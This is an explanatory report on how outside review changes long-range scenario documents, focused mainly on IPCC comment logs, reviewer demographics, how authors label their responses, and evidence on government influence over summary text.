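# How outside review changes long-range scenario documents before publication

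## What is a long-range scenario document, and what counts as outside review?

A long-range scenario document is a published account of how the coming decades might unfold, in narrative, numbers or both. Governments, companies and research groups write such documents to prepare for an uncertain future. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, publishes scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. For decades, American intelligence analysts produced *Global Trends*, an outlook written for each new administration. More recently, forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have also written scenarios, most visibly *AI 2027*, a 2025 story about how very capable AI might arrive.

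Many of these groups seek outside review, which means comments on a draft, before publication, from people who did not help write it. A colleague at the same institution can be an outside reviewer, but a co-author cannot. The IPCC (2013) uses a similar definition in its procedures, where an independent expert is someone who did not help prepare the chapter in question. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research institute RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), language models wrote most of the prose, and the human researchers then caught invented citations, outdated facts and overconfident claims. This checking was extensive, but it was not outside review because the researchers are the report's named authors.

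### Scenario, forecast and projection

The IPCC's *AR6 WGIII Annex I*, the glossary to its 2022 report on cutting emissions, defines a scenario as a plausible account of how the future may develop, based on consistent assumptions about driving forces such as prices or the pace of technological change. It distinguishes scenarios from predictions and forecasts. A projection is a narrower term for a possible future course of some quantity, often the output of a model, which holds only if the assumptions behind it hold. According to *Definitions and Role of Scenarios*, from the IPCC's 2001 assessment, a projection becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely". *Scenario forecasting*, an OTexts textbook chapter, also distinguishes forecasts, which aim at a likely outcome, from scenarios, which may have a low probability.

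An imaginary document about European energy could contain all three:

- **Scenario:** "By 2045 cheap home batteries have let most European households leave the electricity grid, and half of the continent's power companies have closed."
- **Forecast:** "There is a 70 per cent chance that at least ten million European homes will have a battery by the end of 2035."
- **Projection:** "If prices fall by 8 per cent a year, a battery that costs €5,000 in 2025 will cost about €940 in 2045."

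The projection's arithmetic is sound even if prices actually fall by 2 per cent a year. The forecast's author commits to a probability. The scenario is neither a calculation nor a commitment to a probability, though its author may well have drawn on the projection. Climate researchers work this way with integrated assessment models, computer models that combine the economy, energy, land and climate. They enter assumptions about population and growth, and the models calculate projected emissions.

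Practitioners do not separate these terms so neatly. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) describes the definition of core concepts as a persistent challenge for futures studies. The IPCC's 2001 text gives two senses of "projection" and includes an argument that a range of futures with probabilities attached needs a new name, somewhere between scenario and forecast. Usage outside research is looser still. *Anticipating the Future* (2025), an introductory post on these terms, illustrates scenarios with the different outcomes that might follow an election or a policy change. Sarma and colleagues recommend blurring the distinction on purpose. They advise officials to treat forecasts of human-level AI as military planners treat contingencies, which they plan for because the events are plausible and consequential, whatever their exact odds.

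The label matters for review because it determines which criticisms apply. If a reviewer objects that the battery story is improbable, the authors may reply that they never claimed it was probable. That reply is fair if the document offers one picture among several, but not if the authors expect readers to plan around that single picture. The objection has even less force against what the IPCC's 2001 text calls a normative scenario, which describes a prescribed future, such as a world that meets a chosen limit on greenhouse gases. An exploratory scenario, by contrast, follows present conditions forward.

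### Why nobody can check the claim at the time

A reviewer in 2026 cannot check a scenario for 2045 against what happened. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) defines long-range forecasts as those looking at least ten years ahead, and notes that a proper experiment on methods for making them would therefore take at least ten years. Muehlhauser studied old forecasts instead and found them hard to learn from. Some were precise enough to check, such as a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Others were too vague, such as a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Even precise forecasts could be hard to check. The two available sources for checking a 1967 estimate of how many Americans would be 14 or older in 2000 disagreed, and one of them started at age 15. Most forecasters also did not say how confident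 they were.

Forecasts about human-level AI are in a worse position because, as Sarma and colleagues observe, the field has no resolved forecasts to calibrate forecasters against.

Scenarios are hard to judge even after the years they describe have passed. Suppose a scenario has European households leaving the grid by 2045 because batteries become cheap. If those households are still on the grid in 2045, the scenario's writers can reply that prices did not fall as they assumed, and that they never called it likely. A reviewer therefore has to check whether the statements about the present are true, whether the sources support them, whether the arithmetic is right, whether the parts are consistent, and whether the assumptions are reasonable. A reviewer can also ask for claims that somebody will later be able to mark right or wrong. Events will soon test the opening pages of a scenario that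 starts next year, but usually after the review has closed.

### Who comments, and who decides

In an **open call for comments**, the organisers let people volunteer as reviewers. The IPCC (2020) accepts anyone who registers and can show some relevant qualification. Reviewers may comment on anything from one sentence to a whole chapter, on substance or structure, and they often point to a published study that the authors missed. They agree not to quote or circulate the draft.

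The authors decide what happens to each comment. Edwards (2022), who was a lead author of the IPCC's most recent volume on physical climate science, writes in *Peer Review* that a journal's referee can recommend that the editor reject a paper, whereas an IPCC reviewer can only recommend changes. The authors must still answer every reviewer and give a reason for each suggestion they reject. Review editors, senior people who did not write the chapter, check that they do so. The IPCC procedures provide for two to four review editors per chapter.

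Invited experts are readers chosen by the authors or their institution. Sarma and colleagues thank twenty people by name for feedback, including Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for expecting AI to change society slowly. The authors generally decide alone what to change, although RAND also has its own quality assurance staff. RAND gives its funders no influence over findings. Readers can learn from the acknowledgments who commented, but not what each person asked for or whether the authors agreed.

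A **red cell** is a team assigned to argue against the prevailing analysis or to write an alternative to it. Its members control their own text, but the authors or the manager who commissioned the team decide whether any of it reaches the main document. The manager can also circulate the two texts side by side. Sarma and colleagues want something similar for the most influential models of AI progress, with independent people attacking the core assumptions.

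In a tabletop exercise, people act out the scenario in assigned roles, such as a government or a company, to see where it leads. The players may never write a comment. Instead, the authors or the game's organisers watch and decide which moves revealed a flaw in the draft and which were merely odd play. This gives them more discretion than they have over written comments. A game counts as outside review only if some of the players are not authors and the authors can still change the text.

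Some outside reviewers are sponsors with the power to approve a document. They decide, and the authors advise or comply. Governments have this power over the IPCC's Summary for Policymakers, the short version of each report, which they approve line by line. IPCC procedures call for consulting the full report's lead authors so that the summary stays consistent with their findings. The authors remain responsible for the chapters, which governments accept without line-by-line approval. One report can therefore include some pages that reviewers only comment on and others that they must approve.

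A sponsor can also stop a document outright. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, as US Director of National Intelligence, closed the unit that wrote *Global Trends*. According to the *Fact Sheet* from her office (ODNI), her team had reviewed the draft 2025 edition and judged that it broke professional standards and pushed a political agenda. Former national security adviser Jake Sullivan rejected that charge, according to SAN's *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*.

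### Six depths of change

Depth of change means how far a revision reaches into a document. The battery scenario can serve as an example: "By 2045 cheap home batteries have let most European households leave the electricity grid, and half of the continent's power companies have closed."

| Depth | A comment aimed at it | What the authors would have to alter |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Does 'leave the grid' mean cancelling the connection, or just buying less power?" | A phrase |
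| Evidence | "Your battery prices come from a manufacturer's brochure. Use an independent survey." | The support under the claim |
| Numbers | "Your own price table gets you to a fifth of companies closing, not half." | The figure, and any that depend on it |
| Structure | "Factories don't appear until forty pages later. Treat them together with homes, and add a scenario in which the grid survives." | The order of the parts, or the set of scenarios |
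| Premise | "All of this needs prices to fall every year until 2045. What if they stop in 2030?" | The assumption on which the whole scenario rests |
| Whether the document appears at all | "Grid companies will cut repairs if they believe this. Don't publish." | Everything |

A shallow revision can still be important. Edwards notes that tiny wording changes in an IPCC summary can greatly affect how policymakers receive it, and a switch from "will" to "could" may affect readers more than a new chapter.

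The depth of a comment does not determine the depth of the response. Suppose a reviewer challenges a scenario's premise by asking what happens if prices stall in 2030. The authors could build a new scenario, or they could insert "if prices keep falling," which changes only the wording. Anyone who counts accepted comments without recording the depth of both the comment and the response will overstate the effect of review.

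### Absorbed, rejected, overlooked

A criticism is *absorbed* if it led to a traceable change in the document, *rejected* if it led to no change but the authors answered it with a reason, and *overlooked* if it led to no change and got no adequate answer.

If a reviewer asks for a fifth instead of half, the authors absorb the comment by changing the figure to a fifth. They reject it by keeping half and explaining that the price table leaves out connection fees, which rise for the remaining customers as others leave. They overlook it if they keep half without giving a reason, even if they write "noted".

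Comments are hard to classify when it is unclear whether the reply was "adequate". Edwards lists the usual grounds on which IPCC authors refuse a comment: it is out of scope, it lacks support in peer-reviewed literature, or it comes with no evidence. Each can be a good reason or a way to avoid engaging, and Edwards admits to having sometimes deflected comments by arguing that the IPCC may not prescribe policy. Anyone sorting comments into the three groups therefore has to check whether the reply addresses the criticism, not just whether there is a reply. Careful readers will sometimes disagree, and the boundary between rejected and overlooked comments is less clear than the boundary between either group and absorbed comments.

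### Tracing a change, and what tracing misses

The most direct way to study the effect of review is to compare the review draft with the published text, which is possible for IPCC reports because the IPCC releases its drafts once a report is final. A comparison shows what changed but not why. Edwards describes how IPCC authors keep rewriting during the roughly four months in which staff send out the first full draft, wait for comments and compile them, so much of the text that reviewers read is gone by the time the authors see the comments. Authors also respond to news. While reviewers were reading the RAND report, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within minutes of each other, and Sarma and colleagues added the news to their text. A reader comparing versions could easily credit that change to a reviewer.

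Comment logs, tables that list each comment with the authors' response, link reviewers' requests to changes in the text. They also let researchers look for patterns across many comments. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, use government comments on the draft of an IPCC summary to study whether national ties between authors and governments bias the text. But a log records only what the authors wrote down, and they may mark a comment "accepted" while barely changing the passage. Some replies come very late. Edwards recalls that when the draft was almost final, IPCC staff made chapter teams answer comments they had missed or put off. Logs can also be incomplete. Robertson (2026), in *Blurred boundaries at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, reports that accepted comments from a vice-chair of the IPCC's working group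 on cutting emissions were missing from the published files.

Asking the authors fills some of these gaps. Edwards reveals, as only an author could, that chapter teams may give more weight to a comment with a senior scientist's name on it. Edwards also believes that outside review dramatically improved the first full draft and widened its evidence. Edwards is well informed, but spent months answering comments and never saw the version that the same team would have produced without them.

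None of the three methods can show which changes would have happened without review. Authors also reread their drafts, find their own mistakes and follow the news, so some changes that match a comment would have happened anyway, which makes review seem more effective than it is. The methods can also understate its effect, because authors who expect criticism may take more care from the start, and the errors they avoid don't appear in any draft or log. Muehlhauser finds the same problem in forecasting research, where hardly any studies are designed to show which factors made a forecast accurate. Measuring the effect of review properly would require sending a random selection of drafts to reviewers and holding back the rest. An easier but partial check is for authors to write down the changes they already plan to make before reading any comments.

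## What do reviewers of IPCC reports ask for?

The IPCC's comment logs are public, so anyone can read what reviewers asked authors to change, but few people have studied them closely. Palutikof, Boulter and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the review process in global environmental assessments*, examined comments on the 2007 and 2014 assessments, mainly on the volumes about the impacts of climate change. They concluded that the review was "fit for purpose". Three of them, Field, Mach and Mastrandrea, had edited the 2014 impacts volume, so they were partly judging their own process, and their criticisms of it deserve more weight as a result.

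### From outline to approved summary

Governments approve an outline that fixes the list of chapters before writing starts, so a reviewer who asks for different chapters is too late.

The authors then write a zero-order draft, a rough version for informal review by invited experts. For the next impacts volume this round ran from 23 February to 2 April 2026, according to the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026). The formal review has three rounds:

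1. Experts comment on the **first-order draft**. The round lasts about eight weeks.
2. Experts and governments comment at the same time on the **second-order draft**, which comes with a first draft of the Summary for Policymakers.
3. Governments alone send written comments on the **revised summary**, then meet to approve it line by line.

The staff who manage each working group's report, called its technical support unit, compile a comment log for each chapter. The IPCC's *Second Order Draft Review Comments and Responses* for a chapter on cities has columns for page and line, comment, response, and the reviewer's name, affiliation and country. In one entry, a reviewer recommends their own study of what urban services cost when residents have to improvise them.

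Review editors check how authors handle comments, help to find reviewers, advise on contentious points and make sure that real disagreements appear in the text. They join at the same time as the authors, but Palutikof and colleagues found that they became fully active only after the authors had dealt with the first round of comments. On the IPCC's current special report, about climate change and cities, they joined the chapter teams a little earlier, at the January 2026 meeting where authors worked through the first-round comments.

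### How many comments arrive

The 2014 impacts volume drew 19,598 comments on its first-order draft, from 563 experts, and 28,544 on its second, from 452 experts and 33 governments. For the assessment completed in 2023, the IPCC counted 206,478 comments, including 6,841 on the report that drew the three volumes together:

| Volume | First-order draft | Second-order draft | Final government review |
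|---|---|---|---|
| Physical science | 23,462 | 51,387 | 3,158 |
| Impacts and adaptation | 16,348 | 40,293 | 5,777 |
| Cutting emissions | 21,703 | 32,555 | 4,954 |

In the current, seventh cycle, the first-order draft of the cities report received 32,278 comments between October and December 2025, more than any of those three much broader volumes received at the same stage. The IPCC and its partners advertised the review through sixteen webinars and similar events, including one for each of five African sub-regions. Of the 4,456 people who registered, 1,365 sent comments, an average of about 24 each.

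Evidence about what IPCC reviewers ask for comes from earlier cycles, because people outside the process cannot yet analyse the comments from the current one. The second-order review of the cities report closed on 3 July 2026, but the IPCC will publish comments and responses only once the report is final, which it expects in March 2027. The main volumes are further behind. The IPCC (2026) scheduled the first expert review of the physical science volume for 10 August to 2 October. The Norwegian Environment Agency's call for comments on the impacts volume, *Gi innspill til FNs klimapanel sin andre delrapport* (2026), gave a deadline of 4 December.

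### Who writes them

Palutikof and colleagues found that developed countries supplied at least 80 per cent of reviewers in every volume for which the IPCC listed reviewers separately. Their share for the physical science volumes was 93 per cent in the 2007 assessment and 87 per cent in the next. The United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada together supplied around half of the reviewers of the physical science and impacts volumes.

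Personal contacts seem to strongly affect who reviews the reports. When a Dutch scientist co-chaired the working group on cutting emissions, 61 Dutch experts reviewed its volume. In the next assessment, without a Dutch co-chair, 21 did. The number of German reviewers rose from 30 to 77 when a German became co-chair.

Developed countries dominate less when comments are counted instead of reviewers, at least on regional subjects. They supplied 65 per cent of comments across four chapters of the 2007 impacts volume. Their share was 94 per cent for one draft of the chapter on key vulnerabilities and 24 per cent for one draft of the chapter on Latin America.

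The report's own support staff also review drafts, and they wrote about a quarter of all comments on four chapters of the 2014 impacts volume. The first-order draft of the chapter on Central and South America received only 391 comments, almost half of them from staff. Palutikof and colleagues doubt that the chapter would have had an adequate review without them. The staff count as outside reviewers because they did not write the chapters, but they work for the people in charge of the report. Counting their comments makes the wider scientific community's interest in the chapter look about twice as large as it was. Comparing comment counts between volumes is also risky, because support staff comment in some working groups and not in others.

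### What the comments are about

Palutikof and colleagues sorted the comments on both drafts of those four chapters, which covered food, adaptation planning, Central and South America, and major risks. Two people sorted the comments into ten categories, but they disagreed so often that the team merged the ten into five, after which agreement was satisfactory.

| Final type | Original categories | A typical request |
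|---|---|---|
| Minor | No action; typographic adjustment | Correct a cross-reference |
| Science | Scientific rigour; balance and agreement; content | Reconsider a claim on scientific grounds |
| Reference | Reference | Cite a particular paper |
| Style | Clarity; structure | Move material to another section |
| Policy | Policy relevance; IPCC-related | Write "may" instead of "will" |

Under the first scheme, two careful people could label the same comment differently. A request for a Kenyan example in a passage full of European ones would fit both "balance and agreement", which covered requests for a better mix of developed and developing countries, and "content", which covered requests for an example. Merging the two into the science type solves this problem, but that type then includes everything from a request for one example to an attack on a chapter's main claim.

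Reviewers commented most often on science, which accounted for 48 per cent of comments on the first-order drafts and 54 per cent on the second-order drafts. Minor comments fell from 13 to 10 per cent. Overall, 30 per cent of comments were minor or about style, and the other 70 per cent concerned science, references or policy. Palutikof and colleagues infer that most comments are useful in developing a chapter's science.

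That seems a fair inference, but the 70 per cent is a poor measure of how much change reviewers wanted. It includes requests to replace "will" with "may", which alter one word, but excludes complaints that a whole section is missing, because structure is classed as style. Requests for the IPCC to recommend a policy are classed as "minor" because its mandate rules out such recommendations. None of the five types is specifically for challenges to a premise. Palutikof and colleagues also acknowledge that some reviewers use the reference type to promote their own publications.

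They also leave open what the authors did with the comments, which is a separate question from what reviewers asked for.

### Where in a chapter they fall

To see whether reviewers read whole drafts, Palutikof and colleagues divided every chapter of the 2007 and 2014 impacts volumes into twenty equal blocks of pages and counted the comments on each. On average, the first quarter of a chapter received 35 per cent of the comments, the first half 61 per cent and the first three quarters 82 per cent. If reviewers had spread their comments evenly, the figures would have been 25, 50 and 75.

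In a 40-page chapter with 400 comments, that pattern would put 14 comments on each of the first ten pages and about 7 on each of the last ten. When Palutikof and colleagues left out the executive summaries at the front and counted again, the bias shrank only slightly, so people who read only the summary probably explain little of it. The researchers suspect that length is part of the cause, because drafts often run to nearly a hundred pages and some reviewers give up halfway. Their counting method may also add a little to the bias, because it assigns a comment on a long passage to the block where the passage begins.

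A page may get few comments because it is good. To check, the team read the least-commented pages in eight chapters. Some only gave background, and others were the later pages of long tables that reviewers had already commented on. But 30 per cent of these pages in the 2007 chapters and 70 per cent in the 2014 chapters were ordinary main text. Others contained boxes and case studies on specialised topics. A log doesn't record whether reviewers read such a page and found nothing wrong or never reached it.

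Some passages have the opposite problem and attract too many comments. The 2014 chapter on major risks had a short passage on geo-engineering, meaning deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, which was controversial but not a main subject of the chapter. In the first-order draft, the passage drew 53 comments on a page and a half, or about 35 a page, compared with a chapter average of 10. In the second, it drew 42 comments on a single page, compared with an average of 16. The authors had to answer all of them, which took time from the rest of the chapter. The number of comments is therefore a poor guide to where a draft is weakest. If the battery scenario's price assumptions were on page 35, they might get less scrutiny than a provocative sentence about power companies on page 2.

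Palutikof and colleagues propose recruiting a small group of reviewers for each chapter who commit to reading every draft in full, with specialists assigned to particular sections. The chapter's title page would name these reviewers. At present the IPCC lists all reviewers in an annex, in the same way whether they sent one comment or hundreds. The team also wants shorter drafts and review editors who check that reviewers have covered every section. The IPCC has already moved towards this last proposal by asking review editors, in its guidance for the most recent physical science volume, to report under-reviewed sections.

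### Reading by assignment

Early-career researchers have tried something close to the assigned reading that Palutikof and colleagues recommend. Between 2018 and 2021 the Association of Polar Early Career Scientists and partner networks organised six group reviews of IPCC drafts, with more than 600 participants. *Engagement of early career researchers in collaborative assessments of IPCC reports* (2024) describes the method. The organisers selected applicants, trained them with a guide and a webinar, and assigned each one sections to read. They merged the comments, removed duplicates and irrelevant remarks, and submitted the rest as a group.

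The participants wrote 14,532 comments, and the organisers sent 11,970 of them to the IPCC. In the first of the six reviews, 61 people supplied 17 per cent of the comments the IPCC received on a draft about oceans and ice.

On average, the organisers judged 36 per cent of the comments they sorted to be substantive, meaning that they pointed out an error, a missing topic or a better source. Another 51 per cent were editorial, and 13 per cent were duplicates or unfit to send. The 36 per cent isn't comparable with the 70 per cent in the 2014 chapters, because the organisers sorted raw comments before submission and used three types of their own. Inexperience doesn't obviously explain the gap, since PhD students produced the same mix of comments as postdoctoral researchers and faculty. Only master's students wrote noticeably more editorial comments and fewer substantive ones.

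The group reviews widened the geographic range of reviewers less than participants' citizenships suggest. Participants in the last three were citizens of 77 countries, some of them low-income, but nobody who sent in comments in any of the six group reviews lived in a low-income country. Researchers from poorer countries did take part, but most were working or studying elsewhere.

In the last two reviews, about 60 per cent of survey respondents had no exchange with other reviewers. The benefit came mainly from training, assigned reading and a filter at the end. A small organisation could copy these without arranging debates among its reviewers.

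### What the logs leave out

The IPCC commits to publishing a written response to every comment on the first- and second-order drafts. It makes no such commitment for the informal review of the zero-order draft, when chapters are easiest to change, so any large changes that invited experts prompt at that stage go untraced.

Some of the most useful reviewers are also missing from the later review record, because authors may invite a reviewer with real insight into a specialised topic to become a contributing author, who can then no longer review the chapter. Some governments gather comments from universities and public agencies and submit them together, so one government's entries may represent many experts.

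Even the published entries may be incomplete. In July 2026, Robertson reported that comments by Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, a vice-chair of the working group on cutting emissions, were missing. They concerned the first-order draft of Chapter 3 in the group's most recent volume. Robertson, who had been a lead author of that chapter, posted the public version and the spreadsheet that the chapter team had submitted, taken from the IPCC's internal system. The spreadsheet includes Ürge-Vorsatz's comments and the team's responses. According to Robertson, the public version does not.

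Robertson is not a neutral source, having accused the working group in an earlier open letter of changing the "rules of the game" to suit researchers who build integrated assessment models. Robertson also calls the public file "selectively altered", but the difference between the two files doesn't prove that anyone removed the comments on purpose, since a clerical error would leave the same gap. The complaint went to an academic mailing list, and there is no known public reply from the IPCC. Anyone can check the central claim by comparing the files. If it holds, one log omits comments that the authors accepted, and so understates what review changed in that chapter. That would not show that the logs for other chapters have similar gaps.

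## Which comments do IPCC authors accept, reject or overlook?

Counting the replies in the published logs is a way to start learning what IPCC authors do with comments, but the count can mislead because authors use the same few labels for very different decisions.

### One hundred replies

Chapter 4 of the 2021 volume on physical science projects the global climate under several emissions scenarios. The IPCC log for its second-order draft runs to 294 pages, and nearly every reply opens with a label. The first hundred comments received these:

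| Label | Comments | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Taken into account | 36 | A reviewer wanted a range of dates for reaching 1.5°C of warming, and the authors replied that the new assessment covered all known sources of uncertainty |
| Noted | 30 | A reviewer asked why the chapter left out Antarctic sea ice, and the authors pointed to Chapter 9 |
| Accepted | 16 | A government asked what "long-term" meant, and the authors added a definition |
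| Rejected | 16 | A reviewer wanted an analysis of plastic waste in the sea, which the authors called far outside the chapter's scope |
| Other | 2 | A reviewer spotted stray colons, which the authors left to the copy-editors |

This sample is small and not random. The log follows page order, so the batch covers general remarks on the chapter, its opening pages and the start of its executive summary.

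The authors marked 52 of the hundred comments "accepted" or "taken into account", which suggests that they acted on them. Some of these comments corrected errors. The draft said that the world would probably reach 1.5°C of warming around 2030, ten years earlier than the IPCC had estimated in 2018, and attributed the difference mainly to revised records of past temperatures. Adrian Simmons, a British reviewer, checked this against a later page of the same chapter, which put the revision at about 0.1°C. At the recent rate of warming, that accounts for only about five years, so something else had to explain the other five. The authors accepted the comment and corrected the statement.

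Other comments on the same passage got a less informative answer. The authors marked fifteen of them "accepted" and gave each the same reply, that they had rearranged and modified the paragraphs for clarity and concision. One reviewer had asked them to delete the word "during". Another had advised them to say plainly that the date had moved because of the revised temperature record, the explanation Simmons had faulted. The authors can hardly have followed both Simmons and this reviewer, yet both comments count as accepted.

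The authors use the label "taken into account" even more loosely. An American reviewer, Russell Vose, asked them to swap two sentences so that the best estimate came before the ranges. They replied that they had kept the order because the ranges were more robust. This was a reasonable rejection, but they labelled it "taken into account", which suggests they had accepted the request. Rowan Sutton, a British reviewer, asked for numbers in place of the word "higher" in one passage and "larger" in another. The authors marked one request as rejected and the other as "taken into account", although they explained in both replies that other reviewers wanted less detail.

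Most of the thirty "noted" comments got an adequate answer. Two were compliments, three were unclear to the authors, and others belonged in another chapter. But authors can also easily write "noted" without answering a comment. Three Iranian reviewers submitted the same paragraph, warning that data for West and Central Asia were sparse and that the better data for East Asia should not dominate the interpretation. The authors told two of them that later chapters covered regional matters, and answered the third only with "Noted". By the definitions used so far, the authors rejected this criticism twice and overlooked it once.

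The IPCC log for the whole 2021 volume contains a more serious case. The second-order draft still had many placeholders for results from the newest climate models. Luxembourg and Estonia each asked how anyone would review those results, since the one remaining round would cover only the Summary for Policymakers. Luxembourg suggested opening that round to the missing passages. Both governments received the same reply, that the data had not always been available and that the authors had backed their statements with peer-reviewed publications as far as possible. The reply explained the gaps but did not address who would review the results that filled them.

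Counting is also difficult because a comment can contain several requests. In the IPCC's *First Order Draft Review Comments and Responses*, the log for the earlier draft of the same volume, one reviewer's comment asks for different "frequently asked questions", for explanations of jargon, and for "CO2 emissions" in place of "carbon emissions". In a single reply, the authors accepted the request to explain jargon and rejected the other two.

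### What they turn down, and what they rebuild

Six of the 16 rejections in the Chapter 4 sample were based on the chapter's remit or title. Two reviewers pointed out that the title referred to "near-term information" while most of the projections concerned later decades. They were right, but governments had approved the title with the outline, so the authors could not change it.

The authors gave scientific reasons for few of their rejections. One of these is a good example of how to refuse a comment, because a reader who disagrees can say exactly where. Christophe Cassou, a French climate scientist, wanted the chapter to use every available simulation from every model. The authors refused because some modelling groups had run many more simulations than others, so pooling them all would tilt the average towards those groups' models. Averaging each model's runs first would avoid this, but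 would mix averages of many runs with single runs.

IPCC authors responded differently when reviewers challenged a premise. Jim O'Brien, a reviewer from Ireland, asked them at both the first-order and second-order stages to drop SSP5-8.5, the scenario with the highest emissions. At the first stage O'Brien argued that it assumed growth in emissions like China's in the 1990s, which was very unlikely to recur. The authors replied that there was no scientific basis for calling any one scenario more or less plausible than another. At the second stage O'Brien objected that the scenario implied an unrealistic concentration of carbon dioxide, and the Chapter 4 authors replied that they used the scenarios as input and did not assess them. O'Brien had also submitted comments disputing well-established findings on the causes of warming, which may have made the authors less patient, but neither reply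 depended on who was asking. The authors wrote in the final volume that the likelihood of individual scenarios was "not part of the assessment", so no reviewer of that volume could have persuaded them to drop a scenario for being unlikely.

A milder request about the same premise succeeded. Jan Fuglestvedt, a Norwegian reviewer, asked the authors to explain the chapter's focus on the lowest and highest scenarios but did not object to it. They marked the comment "accepted and implemented". Explaining a choice takes a few sentences, while dropping a scenario would have meant redoing figures and ranges throughout the volume.

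Reviewers got large changes when they asked for a better version of what the authors already meant to write. A German reviewer, Alexander Nauels, called the chapter's treatment of the period after 2100 very weak, with some key sections only a couple of sentences long. The authors strengthened it considerably, partly with newly available simulations that they might have used anyway. Reviewers from the working group on impacts complained about the volume's Technical Summary, a longer, more detailed companion to the Summary for Policymakers. According to the IPCC log, the authors then cut its text by nearly ten pages and dropped or condensed more than twenty figures. In the chapter on short-lived pollutants, the authors completely rewrote the executive summary and removed the section on gaps in knowledge after the first-order review.

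Authors sometimes rejected a comment even when they accepted its argument. Petra Seibert, an Austrian reviewer, asked them at the first stage to treat mountains as a theme throughout the volume. They called this "a valid point" but rejected it because the underlying chapters did not support it. At the next stage, Seibert asked them to at least gather the scattered material in one place. They marked that comment "taken into account" and listed the chapters that contained the material.

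### Why the replies are so uneven

The people replying to review comments were short of time. Connors, Pirani and colleagues (2023), in *IPCC Working Group I Sixth Assessment Report Authors’ Survey*, collected answers in early 2022 from 152 of the 234 authors and review editors of the physical science volume. The surveyors belonged to the team that had managed the volume, so respondents were in effect reporting to their organisers, but they still complained freely. The number of comments on the volume rose by more than 260 per cent between the 2007 and 2021 assessments, and the teams answering them were smaller than in the previous assessment.

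Asked how to improve the review, many respondents said that having to answer every comment in writing was a heavy burden. Several people filled in spreadsheets of replies at once, and somebody then had to merge them, sometimes finding that two authors had answered the same comment. One lead author pointed out that so much changed between the first and second drafts that many replies to first-round comments became obsolete. Torbjörn Törnqvist, an American who reviewed both drafts, found that many first-round comments had concerned a section that the authors had since removed as out of scope.

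The survey also suggests why the label on a comment may not match the revised text. Several chapter teams first gave each comment a rough answer, such as "accepted" or "rejected", and wrote the full reply after revising the text. It was sometimes hard to get authors to return for the second step. If they did not, the label would show what an author intended on first reading, before anyone had made the change. Nobody has measured how often this explains a mismatch. The survey's response rate was lowest, at 50 per cent, among Chapter 4's authors and editors.

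Some respondents suggested standard replies for common comments, software to group similar comments, and an end to written replies on grammar and layout. Others defended the existing system because it was open and made the reports more robust. These views are compatible, since a public log discourages authors from ignoring critics, while replying to comments on grammar and layout takes up their limited time.

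### How often governments change the text

Because labels are unreliable, the best evidence on how often comments succeed comes from a study that did not rely on the labels. Crippa and Bayer examined all 4,954 government comments on the draft Summary for Policymakers of the 2022 volume on cutting emissions. Two research assistants compared the draft with a version showing the changes made after the comments came in. For each comment, they recorded whether the IPCC authors had changed the text in a way that addressed the comment, in wording or spirit, and whether the authors had deleted anything in response.

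The two assistants agreed on 86 per cent of the answers to the first question and 94 per cent of those to the second. Crippa and Bayer settled the 940 comments on which the assistants differed, and the main results were similar when they left those comments out. They removed comments on several passages (598), comments making several points (253), comments from the European Union, which is not a single national government (304), and purely editorial comments (153). That left 3,646 comments.

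IPCC authors incorporated 31 per cent of these comments, and 8 per cent led to a deletion. Some comments count in both figures, such as India's request to delete the word "potential" from one paragraph, which the authors accepted. They also added an explanation to the caption after an American question about why solar and wind power had similar capacity but different shares of the electricity market. Argentina asked for "low carbon options" in place of "plant-based diets", but the authors did not make that change at this stage.

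So governments changed the draft more than a thousand times, and the draft was only about forty pages long. The figure is a poor measure of how deep the changes went, because the coding was deliberately lenient. A new clause in a caption counts the same as a rewritten conclusion. The coding also attributes a change to any comment it addresses, even if something else prompted the change. For both reasons, 31 per cent probably overestimates how often a government's comment caused a substantial change.

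The comments do not reflect every country's concerns equally. In *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*, Bayer and Crippa (2025) found that governments comment more when national interests are at stake, and focus on the passages that matter to them. Dependence on oil, vulnerability to climate change, carbon-intensive land use and high beef consumption all predicted more comments. This need not be obstruction, since a government may be correcting a global summary that overlooks local conditions. But even if IPCC authors treated every comment alike, these interests would still have shaped which comments they received.

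### Do authors favour their own governments?

Crippa and Bayer mainly asked whether IPCC authors treat all governments alike. Comments from the United States and Germany succeeded 37 per cent of the time and Australia's 43 per cent, compared with an average of 31 per cent. These countries supply many authors, but Belgium and St Lucia also did well with few or none.

To test the link, Crippa and Bayer traced each passage of the summary to the chapters behind it and calculated the share of those chapters' authors who were academics working in the commenting country. The American comment about solar and wind power concerned two chapters with 24 authors in total, three of whom (12.5 per cent) worked at American universities.

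Rich countries supply many authors and also have well-staffed ministries that write good comments, so simply comparing countries' author shares with their success would mislead. The statistical model therefore allows for each country's general success rate, and for the fact that some passages attract more changes than others. It tests whether Britain, for example, does better than usual on passages where British academics make up more of the team.

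IPCC authors are more likely to incorporate a country's comment when academics from that country make up more of the author team, with the chance rising by about 0.7 percentage points for each extra percentage point in their share. British academics made up 12 per cent of the team behind a paragraph on energy demand, so a British comment would have a chance about nine points higher than if the team had included none. The modelled probability is 0.43 for a country with no academics on the team and 0.63 for one whose academics make up about a third of it.

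Crippa and Bayer's main text does not explain why the figure of 0.43 is so far above the average of 31 per cent. The 31 per cent is a plain count over all comments, while 0.43 is a prediction from a model that gives every country and every passage its own starting level. The model has to make its predictions for a particular country and passage, or some blend of them, and if those have an above-average starting level, both predictions move up together. In a version without these adjustments, the starting level for a comment with no academics from its own country is about 29 per cent, much closer to the plain count. The rise of about 20 points is therefore the informative part, and 0.43 should not be read as the usual chance of success. The 20 points also apply only when a third of the team comes from the comment's country, which is the top of the observed range, so the typical advantage is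 much smaller.

Even with all its adjustments, the model accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in which comments succeed. The rest presumably depends on what the comments say.

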